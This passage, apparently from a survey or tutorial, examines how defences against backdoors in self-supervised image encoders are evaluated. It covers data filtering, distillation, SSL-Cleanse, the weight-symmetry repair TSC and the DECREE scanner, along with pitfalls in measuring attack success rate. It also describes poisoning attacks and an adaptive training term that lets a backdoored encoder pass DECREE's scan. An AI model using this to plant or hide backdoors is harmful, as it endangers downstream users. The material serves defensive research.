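Density measurements by Li and colleagues make this a realistic concern. In their SimCLR encoder, triggered images were on average closer to each other than to any class of clean images. The nearest neighbours of a triggered test image would therefore probably be triggered training images, if the reference set contained any.

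Let f₀ be the encoder trained on the poisoned data S₀, and f₁ the encoder trained on the filtered data S₁. Let C be a labelled set that is known to be clean, and A(f, S) the ASR of encoder f with reference set S. The reported drop can be split into three parts:

A(f₀, S₀) − A(f₁, S₁) = [A(f₀, S₀) − A(f₀, C)] + [A(f₀, C) − A(f₁, C)] + [A(f₁, C) − A(f₁, S₁)]

Only the middle part compares the two encoders with the same voters. The first part is how much the poisoned images contributed to the old score, and the last part reflects any differences between the filtered set and a clean one.

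In a constructed example, the filter leaves 55 of 2,500 poisoned images, as in the last density-based run, and the evaluator uses a simple count of 200 neighbours. The results might be:

| Encoder | Reference set S₀ (poisoned) | Reference set S₁ (filtered) | Reference set C (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀, trained on poisoned data | 95% | 32% | 30% |
| f₁, trained on filtered data | 93% | 30% | 28% |

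A paper that scored each encoder with its own training data would report a drop in attack success rate from 95% to 30%. With the clean set, the drop is from 30% to 28%. The filter removed enough triggered images that they no longer decide the nearest-neighbour vote, but the new encoder is nearly as vulnerable as the old one.

The error can also make a good filter look bad. With BYOL, PatchSearch left about 13 of 650 poisoned images in the training set. If the new encoder still places pictures with the same conspicuous patch close together, those 13 images can form a majority of the 20 neighbours that vote on a patched test image. The evaluator would then report a high ASR for an encoder that poses little risk to a customer with clean labelled images.

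An extreme case is the 1.0% poisoning rate, where every target-class image carries the trigger. A filter with 99% recall then leaves only about 13 images of that class in the reference set. In a vote of 200 neighbours, the target class can receive at most about 13 votes, so the ASR will be close to zero for almost any encoder.

### Scoring both encoders with one clean reference set

The remedy is to choose the labelled images once and use them for every encoder:

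1. Before poisoning the data, set aside the same number of labelled images from each class and keep them out of all pre-training. If the filter could delete some of them, the old encoder would have seen them and the new one would not.
2. Pre-train encoders on the poisoned data, on the filtered data and on the original clean data, with the same settings. Pre-train a fourth on the poisoned data after deleting as many random images as the filter did. Repeat with several random seeds.
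3. Encode the reference images separately with each encoder, and run the vote with the same k and temperature.
4. Train a new linear probe for each encoder on the same images and labels.
5. Report clean accuracy and ASR for both classifiers, next to the filter's recall and false positive rate.

The encoder trained after random deletion shows how much the ASR changes when the dataset is smaller and the training run is different. In the DEFUSE experiment, such an encoder could have shown whether the increase after DBCL was due to chance.

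A defender with images from the web doesn't know which ones are poisoned, so they can't set aside clean images in advance, but they can collect a small labelled set from a trusted source and inspect it. Thirteen images for each of 100 classes makes 1,300, about as many as Tejankar and colleagues used for their probes. Measuring nearest-neighbour accuracy with such a small set requires a small k. The defender also doesn't know the trigger, so they can measure the ASR only for triggers that the filter has recovered or that they have planted in a test dataset.

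### Measured results and predictions

None of the four studies of encoder filters reports measuring ASR with a nearest-neighbour vote. The last column of the table is a prediction from the analysis above, assuming a vote of 200 neighbours drawn from each encoder's own training data.

| Study | Classifier behind the ASR | Measured ASR, before and after filtering | Prediction for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
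| Tejankar and colleagues | Linear, clean labels | 42.0% to 0.7% (BYOL) | A higher ASR before filtering, because 650 poisoned images can fill the vote; a low one afterwards |
| *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* | Linear, clean labels | 38.8% to 0.7% (0.5% poisoning) | The same |
| *DEFUSE*, SSL-Backdoor without the classifier | Linear, source of labels not described | 51.2% to 49.1% | Little change, because more than half the poisoned images remain and can still fill the vote |
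| Li and colleagues, N_min = 100 | Not named | 98.3% to 43.8% (1% poisoning) | A larger drop, because the 100 remaining images can supply at most half the votes |

The PatchSearch and PoisonCAM studies both trained their classifiers on clean labelled images, so a change in those images cannot explain the measured drops in ASR. A nearest-neighbour vote with a clean reference set should also give a low ASR after filtering, because so little poison remains. The ASR before filtering is harder to predict, because a vote and a linear probe can disagree about triggered images that lie far from all clean ones. Anyone who still has the encoders could check both cases without further pre-training by encoding the reference and test images once with each encoder.

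## Judging a defence that repairs or scans a finished encoder

Somebody who downloads a finished encoder usually has no access to its pre-training data, so they cannot filter the data and train again. They can try to repair the encoder with a small set of clean images, or scan it and discard it if the scan finds a backdoor. A repair produces another encoder, which an evaluator can score for clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). A low ASR may mean that the backdoor is gone, that the encoder has lost many of its features, or that the attached classifier cannot reveal the trigger's remaining effects. A scan reports only whether it found a backdoor, not an ASR.

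### Distillation on clean images

In distillation, a new encoder (the student) learns to imitate the suspect one (the teacher). Saha and colleagues tested this defence with an existing method, CompRess:

1. Collect clean, unlabelled images and pick a random set of anchor images.
2. Encode an image with the teacher, measure its similarity to the teacher's vector for each anchor, and turn the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1.
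3. Encode the same image with the student and compare it with the same anchor vectors.
4. Adjust the student until its probabilities match the teacher's.

The student is not trained on images with the trigger, so it should not learn to associate the trigger with the target class. The teachers were MoCo v2 encoders pre-trained on ImageNet-100 with 1% poisoning. The table shows average linear-probe results, including the false positives on triggered images and the ASR calculated from them.

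| Encoder | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | False positives without trigger | False positives with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 49.9% | 47.0% | 23 | 23 | 0.5% |
| Backdoored teacher | 50.1% | 31.8% | 26 | 1,683 | 34.0% |
| Student, 25% of the data | 44.6% | 42.0% | 35 | 38 | 0.8% |
| Student, 10% of the data | 38.3% | 35.7% | 41 | 45 | 0.9% |
| Student, 5% of the data | 32.1% | 29.4% | 41 | 54 | 1.1% |

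With 25% of the data, or about 32,000 clean images, the ASR fell almost to the level of the clean encoder, and clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points. With 5% of the data, clean accuracy fell by 18 points.

Most of the 38 remaining false positives are unrelated to the trigger, because the same classifier makes 35 of them on untouched images. Accuracy also suggests that the backdoor is gone, since the trigger lowers it by 2.6 points for this student, compared with 18.3 for the teacher and 2.9 for the clean encoder.

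The number of false positives rises as the students' accuracy falls. The trigger adds about three false positives with 25% of the data and about 13 with 5%. This suggests that the loss of features did not remove the backdoor, because the students that lost the most features should then have the fewest false positives. But the differences are small, and the ASR is so low for all three students that this is weak evidence. The probes also used only 1% of the labels, and a larger labelled set might reveal more of the backdoor.

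### Separating backdoor removal from feature loss

An encoder that recognises fewer patterns may also fail to recognise the trigger. To find out how much this contributes, an evaluator can train four students with the same settings and the same number of images:

- **The defence itself:** the backdoored teacher with clean images.
- **A clean teacher with the same clean images.** Its loss of accuracy is the cost of distillation when there is no backdoor to remove, and its ASR is the right baseline for the defence.
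- **The backdoored teacher with images from the poisoned dataset.** This student should lose about as many features as the first, but it sees the trigger. A quarter of the data at 1% poisoning includes about 320 poisoned images.
- **No teacher, only self-supervised training on the clean images.** If this encoder is as accurate as the first student, the defender has no reason to imitate a suspect encoder.

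The third student is the most direct test. If its clean accuracy is about 45% and its ASR is still close to 30%, losing features does not remove the backdoor, and the defence works because its images are clean. If its ASR is also about 1%, distillation weakens the backdoor along with other features, whichever images the defender uses.

The comparison also works for other repairs. Many have a setting that controls their strength, and an evaluator can plot ASR against clean accuracy as this setting changes. A repair that targets the backdoor should lower the ASR long before it lowers accuracy much.

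### SSL-Cleanse

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that first looks for the trigger and then trains the encoder to ignore it. The defender needs some unlabelled images, which can come from outside the original training set. In the main ImageNet-100 experiments, these images amounted to 10% of the training data.

1. Encode the images and estimate how many clusters their vectors form. The method tries many values for the number of clusters, scores how well separated the clusters are, and averages the scores of neighbouring values to reduce noise. On ImageNet-100 it arrived at 100 clusters. Without the averaging, it arrived at 20.
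2. For each cluster, search for the smallest change that moves images from other clusters into it. One search looks for a small patch and another for a faint change to the whole image.
3. Compare the changes across clusters. If one is much smaller than the rest, treat it as a trigger and the encoder as backdoored.
4. Keep a frozen copy of the encoder and train a second copy. Make two altered views of an image, and add a recovered trigger to one of them half the time. Train the second copy to give this view the vector that the frozen copy gives the other, untriggered view.

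For step 3, let x be the size of one cluster's trigger, and let MAD be the median distance of all the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index is

M = |x − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

and a small trigger with an index above 2 counts as an outlier.

The repair results cover SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, with BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2. The figures are averages over the three pre-training methods.

| Data | Attack | Clean accuracy before repair | After | ASR before repair | After |
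|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor | 83.1% | 81.9% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 81.8% | 80.7% | 73.3% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 60.8% | 59.6% | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 52.3% | 50.9% | 41.9% | 0.3% |

The mean ASR of 0.3% in the paper's abstract applies only to ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10 the mean is 1.2%. Both are about as low as can be expected, because even a classifier that ignores the trigger makes some errors. If it were 55% accurate on 100 equally large classes, it would still assign about 0.5% of non-target images to an average class. Accuracy fell by only about 1.2 points, so a large loss of features cannot explain the result. The paper does not name the classifier used to measure these figures.

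The repair trains against the trigger that the scan recovers, so it can't fix a backdoored encoder that the scan misses. In a test on 600 backdoored and 600 clean encoders, the scan found 450 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 74 of the clean ones. On ImageNet-100 it missed 61 of 300. If the published ASRs after repair cover only flagged encoders, and the missed ones kept the average ASR from before repair, the mean over all the backdoored ImageNet-100 encoders would be about 7.5%, not 0.3%. The true figure could be lower if the scan mostly misses weak backdoors. An evaluator should therefore run the whole defence on every encoder and include the missed ones in the average.

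Zheng and colleagues also tested BYOL encoders with a CIFAR-10 backdoor on other tasks. The repair lowered the ASR from 36.6% to 1.8% on STL-10 and from 38.3% to 1.0% on GTSRB. The GTSRB result is hard to interpret because the dataset contains only traffic signs, none of which is a CIFAR-10 class, and the table doesn't identify which sign counts as the target. If the target was the sign that received the most triggered images before the repair, those images could now mostly be classified as a different sign, even with an ASR of 1.0%.

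### The weight-symmetry defence

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) presents TSC, a method that repairs an encoder without looking for the trigger. TSC relies on the fact that swapping two neurons within a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so many different sets of weights describe the same encoder.

1. Copy the encoder and reorder the copy's neurons so that they match the original's as poorly as possible. The copy still gives exactly the same outputs.
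2. Connect the two sets of weights by a curve, and train the middle of the curve on clean images with the original self-supervised method. Take the encoder a quarter of the way along.
3. Reorder this encoder's neurons to match the original as closely as possible. Train a second curve between the two, and again take the encoder a quarter of the way along.
4. Fine-tune slightly and repeat the process once.

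If θ_A and θ_B are the weights at the two ends, the curve is

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B

Training changes only θ_M, and t = 0.25 gives the encoder a quarter of the way along the curve. The first curve is supposed to lead away from weights that respond to the trigger, and the second restores some of the lost accuracy. The paper proves that an upper bound on the loss along a curve is higher when the neurons at its ends match poorly. A higher bound allows a higher loss on triggered images but does not guarantee it, so the evidence that the defence works comes from the experiments.

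TSC requires the defender to know how the encoder was trained and, for SimCLR encoders, to have 5% of the clean training data. The researchers applied TSC to encoders with a BadEncoder backdoor and trained linear probes on STL-10, GTSRB and SVHN. Each task had its own encoder with a target class from that task. They compared TSC with MCR, an older repair that draws a curve between the backdoored model and a slightly fine-tuned version of it, without reordering neurons. The ASR was about 99% or higher before every repair.

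| Pre-training data | Task | Clean accuracy before | After MCR | After TSC | ASR after MCR | ASR after TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.7% | 74.9% | 71.1% | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.1% | 75.5% | 77.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 63.1% | 57.4% | 64.1% | 65.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet | STL-10 | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet | GTSRB | 75.9% | 72.4% | 69.5% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
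| ImageNet | SVHN | 72.6% | 71.3% | 66.4% | 34.2% | 3.6% |

TSC lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average, and MCR lowered it by 3.8. On STL-10 with ImageNet pre-training, TSC lowered accuracy by 7.9 points and ended with a slightly higher ASR than MCR. Repairing a clean encoder as a control, as in the distillation test, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the repair alone.

The researchers chose the repair settings for self-supervised encoders after plotting accuracy and ASR for BadEncoder on STL-10, which is also one of the six tasks in the table. They used a stronger repair than the plot required, and used it for every task, which limits the bias from tuning on a task they also report. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not make this plot, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

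### How a success cut-off changes the verdict

The paper counts a defence as successful if the ASR falls below 15%. It states this rule in the set-up, before both the supervised and the self-supervised results, so the rule also applies to the table above, although colour marks successes and failures only in the supervised results. TSC succeeds on all six tasks and MCR on four, but their ranking depends on the cut-off.

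| Cut-off | Tasks where MCR succeeds | Tasks where TSC succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 |
| 5% | 3 | 4 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 |

At 2%, MCR did better. It either removed nearly all of the backdoor or left a large part of it, whereas TSC gave moderately low rates in every case. A defender who wants to avoid the worst outcomes might prefer TSC, and one who knows the task is classifying traffic signs might prefer MCR.

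A fixed cut-off also has a different meaning for each task. With ten equally large classes, 15% is 1.5 times the rate of random guessing. With 100 classes, it is 15 times that rate. For GTSRB's 43 classes, a classifier with the accuracies in the table that ignored the trigger would assign about 0.5–0.7% of non-target images to an average class. MCR is at or below this level on both GTSRB encoders, while TSC is about three and nine times above it. (The classes differ in size, so the comparison is rough.)

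The cut-off may be too strict on SVHN. The clean encoders that Jia and colleagues tested there had ASRs of 37.5% and 46.1%, so a defence that returned either encoder would count as a failure. MCR's 34.2% could therefore be close to the baseline, although its 65.6% clearly is not. Only a baseline measured with the same linear probe could show whether the 34.2% is close.

The initial ASR also matters. In the supervised experiments, one attack on ImageNet-100 had an ASR of only 0.6% before any defence. Every defence passes the cut-off in this case, but so does the undefended model. The researchers acknowledge that such attacks were unsuccessful and include them for completeness.

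Variation between encoders can also determine whether a defence is judged to succeed. The paper describes an adaptive attack that retrains the encoder to survive TSC, which should make the attack harder to remove. On SVHN with CIFAR-10 pre-training, however, TSC lowered the ASR to 5.1% for the adaptive attack, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary one. With a cut-off of 10%, TSC would be judged to fail only against the ordinary attack.

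A better criterion is the difference between the repaired encoder's ASR and that of a clean encoder after the same repair. The evaluator should set limits on this difference and on the loss of accuracy before seeing the results, and should test several encoders. The evaluator should also report the ASRs themselves so that readers can apply their own limits.

### What a low linear ASR leaves open

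A linear probe can only assign the classes it has learned. In a constructed example, a probe scores "truck" by an image's first feature and "bird" by its second. Before the repair, every triggered image has the vector (1, 0, 0), so the probe labels it "truck", the target class. After the repair, every triggered image has the vector (0.1, 0.2, 0.97), so the probe labels it "bird" and the ASR is 0%. If another user's probe has a third class, "bus", scored by the third feature, it labels every triggered image "bus". The repair changed the vector that the trigger produces, but the trigger still controls the label.

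Low accuracy on triggered images is a first warning of a backdoor, because the two-class probe labels all triggered trucks "bird". The distillation defence passes this check, since the trigger lowers its students' accuracy about as much as it lowers a clean encoder's. The main results for SSL-Cleanse and TSC include accuracy only on clean images, so readers cannot apply the same check to them.

A nearest-neighbour vote is an easy way to look for other classes because it needs no training. The evaluator can encode a clean reference set with many classes, such as the full ImageNet, and record which class receives the most triggered images. The vote can miss a trigger that sends images to an empty part of the feature space, where the nearest neighbours may belong to several classes.

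Measuring the movement of the features requires no classes at all. If f is the repaired encoder and T(x) is image x with the trigger, two useful quantities are

movement = 1 − average of cos(f(xᵢ), f(T(xᵢ))) over all images i

concentration = average of cos(f(T(xᵢ)), f(T(xⱼ))) over all pairs − the same average without the trigger

Movement measures how far the trigger shifts each image, and concentration shows whether the triggered images end up in the same place. The CIFAR-10 similarities that Feng and colleagues measured give a concentration of 0.07 for the clean encoder and 0.75 for the backdoored one. In the bus example, the triggered images all have the same vector, so their average similarity is 1 even though the ASR is 0%. If movement is large but concentration is small, the trigger damages the features without giving the attacker a predictable result.

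Both quantities need a clean encoder for comparison, ideally one that has gone through the same repair. They also need to be reported with clean accuracy, because an encoder that gives every image almost the same vector is useless even though it has little movement and little concentration.

The CLIP experiments on TSC are a partial re-test. The researchers put one backdoor with the target "truck" into a CLIP image encoder and repaired the encoder with about 120,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. They then tested it on three datasets with both a linear probe and zero-shot classification, adding truck images to the two datasets that had none.

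| Dataset | Linear ASR before | Linear ASR after TSC | Zero-shot ASR before | Zero-shot ASR after TSC | Linear accuracy before | Linear accuracy after TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 0.9% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Food101 | 97.9% | 1.0% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| VOC2007 | 99.8% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 1.5% | 76.1% | 78.4% |

The two classifiers lead to the same conclusion on all three datasets, as does any reasonable cut-off. MCR left the ASR above 96% in every case. These results make it unlikely that the low ASR depends on one particular set of labels, but they are all for the same target class. Accuracy rose on VOC2007, possibly because its photographs resemble those in MS-COCO. A repair can thus add features as well as remove them, and a small overall change in accuracy can hide both.

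A repair might only weaken the connection between the trigger and the target class, and later fine-tuning could strengthen it again. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR in the earlier comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, but those encoders had not been repaired. To check whether the backdoor returns, an evaluator can fine-tune the repaired encoder and a clean one on the same clean labelled images, then measure the ASR on both. A harder test adds a few triggered images to the fine-tuning data. If the repaired encoder learns the backdoor from fewer such images than the clean one, some trace of it has survived.

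### Scanning an encoder without a classifier

DECREE, the detector that Feng and colleagues presented at CVPR 2023, searches for a small pattern that makes all images look alike to the encoder. Let m be a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and t a pattern of colours. The stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

1. Start with a random mask and pattern, and stamp them onto a batch of unlabelled images.
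2. Encode the stamped images and compute the average cosine similarity over all pairs.
3. Adjust m and t to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
4. Divide the size of the mask by the largest size an input image can have. If the result is below 0.1, classify the encoder as backdoored.

Adding a small pattern to different images is enough to make a backdoored encoder give them similar embeddings, because it already maps triggered images to one region, whereas a clean encoder requires a large pattern. Searching for the pattern takes 15 to 20 seconds for a CIFAR-10 encoder. The search normally uses 1,000 images, but 50 gave nearly the same result, and the images can come from a different dataset.

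Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. However, they included attacks with an image as the target only if the ASR was at least 99%, so the test provides little evidence of how well DECREE detects weaker backdoors.

DECREE's search uses no classes, so its result applies to the encoder and not to any user's task. It detected all 99 encoders whose backdoor used an image of a "one" from SVHN as its target. A customer who classifies traffic signs would receive the same warning as one who reads house numbers, although only the second customer's task includes the target class. This is an advantage before an encoder is published, when nobody knows its future uses, but it also means that a positive scan does not estimate an ASR.

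A negative scan does not guarantee a low ASR either. To evade the scan, Feng and colleagues trained encoders with an extra loss term that pushes the embeddings of triggered images apart. Each row of the table is an average over ten encoders with "truck" as the target class, and the verdict is based on comparing that average with the threshold.

| Weight of the extra term | ASR on STL-10 | Relative size of the recovered trigger | Verdict |
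|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 | Backdoored |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 | Backdoored |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 | Clean |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 | Clean |

Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade the scan while keeping a high ASR. But a user might reasonably see an encoder that passes with an ASR of 70% as a serious failure. Triggered images only have to cross a class boundary to change label, and they can do that without reaching a similarity of 0.99. Researchers have since reported other attacks that pass scans of this kind.

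DECREE also missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, the two attacks that SSL-Cleanse targets. The relative size of the recovered trigger was about 0.23 for both, well above the threshold. Feng and colleagues attribute the SSL-Backdoor miss to an ASR below 10% in their test, and the CTRL miss to a trigger that covers the whole image. DECREE did detect CorruptEncoder, but its value of about 0.08 was close to the threshold.

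### Scanning a probe and measuring its ASR

Zheng and colleagues argue that attaching linear probes to an encoder and scanning the resulting classifiers does not solve the problem. They pre-trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with "airplane" as the target, attached probes for three tasks, and ran Neural Cleanse and ABS on the resulting classifiers. Neural Cleanse flags a classifier with an index above 2, and ABS flags one with a score above 0.88.

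| Attack | Probe's task | Neural Cleanse index | ABS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| SSL-Backdoor | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| SSL-Backdoor | GTSRB | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| CTRL | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |

The scanners found only the patch attack on the task with the same classes as the pre-training data, and both scores barely crossed the threshold. STL-10 also contains airplanes, so a missing target class cannot explain the failures there. The earlier scans by Feng and colleagues, in which the probes without the target class passed, therefore show only part of the problem.

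These results concern a defender who does not know the trigger. They are not evidence against using linear probes to measure ASR when the evaluator has the trigger. Applying a known trigger to a probe's test images is much easier than finding an unknown one by optimisation, so the same probe can have a high ASR and still pass a scan.

As with DEFUSE, a test in which half the samples are backdoored makes a scan's warnings look too reliable. If only one encoder in 100 were backdoored, about 94% of SSL-Cleanse's warnings would be false alarms, and a defender who discarded every flagged encoder would lose many good ones. Repairing them instead could do much less harm, but the loss of accuracy has to be measured on repaired clean encoders, since clean encoders would make up most of those flagged.
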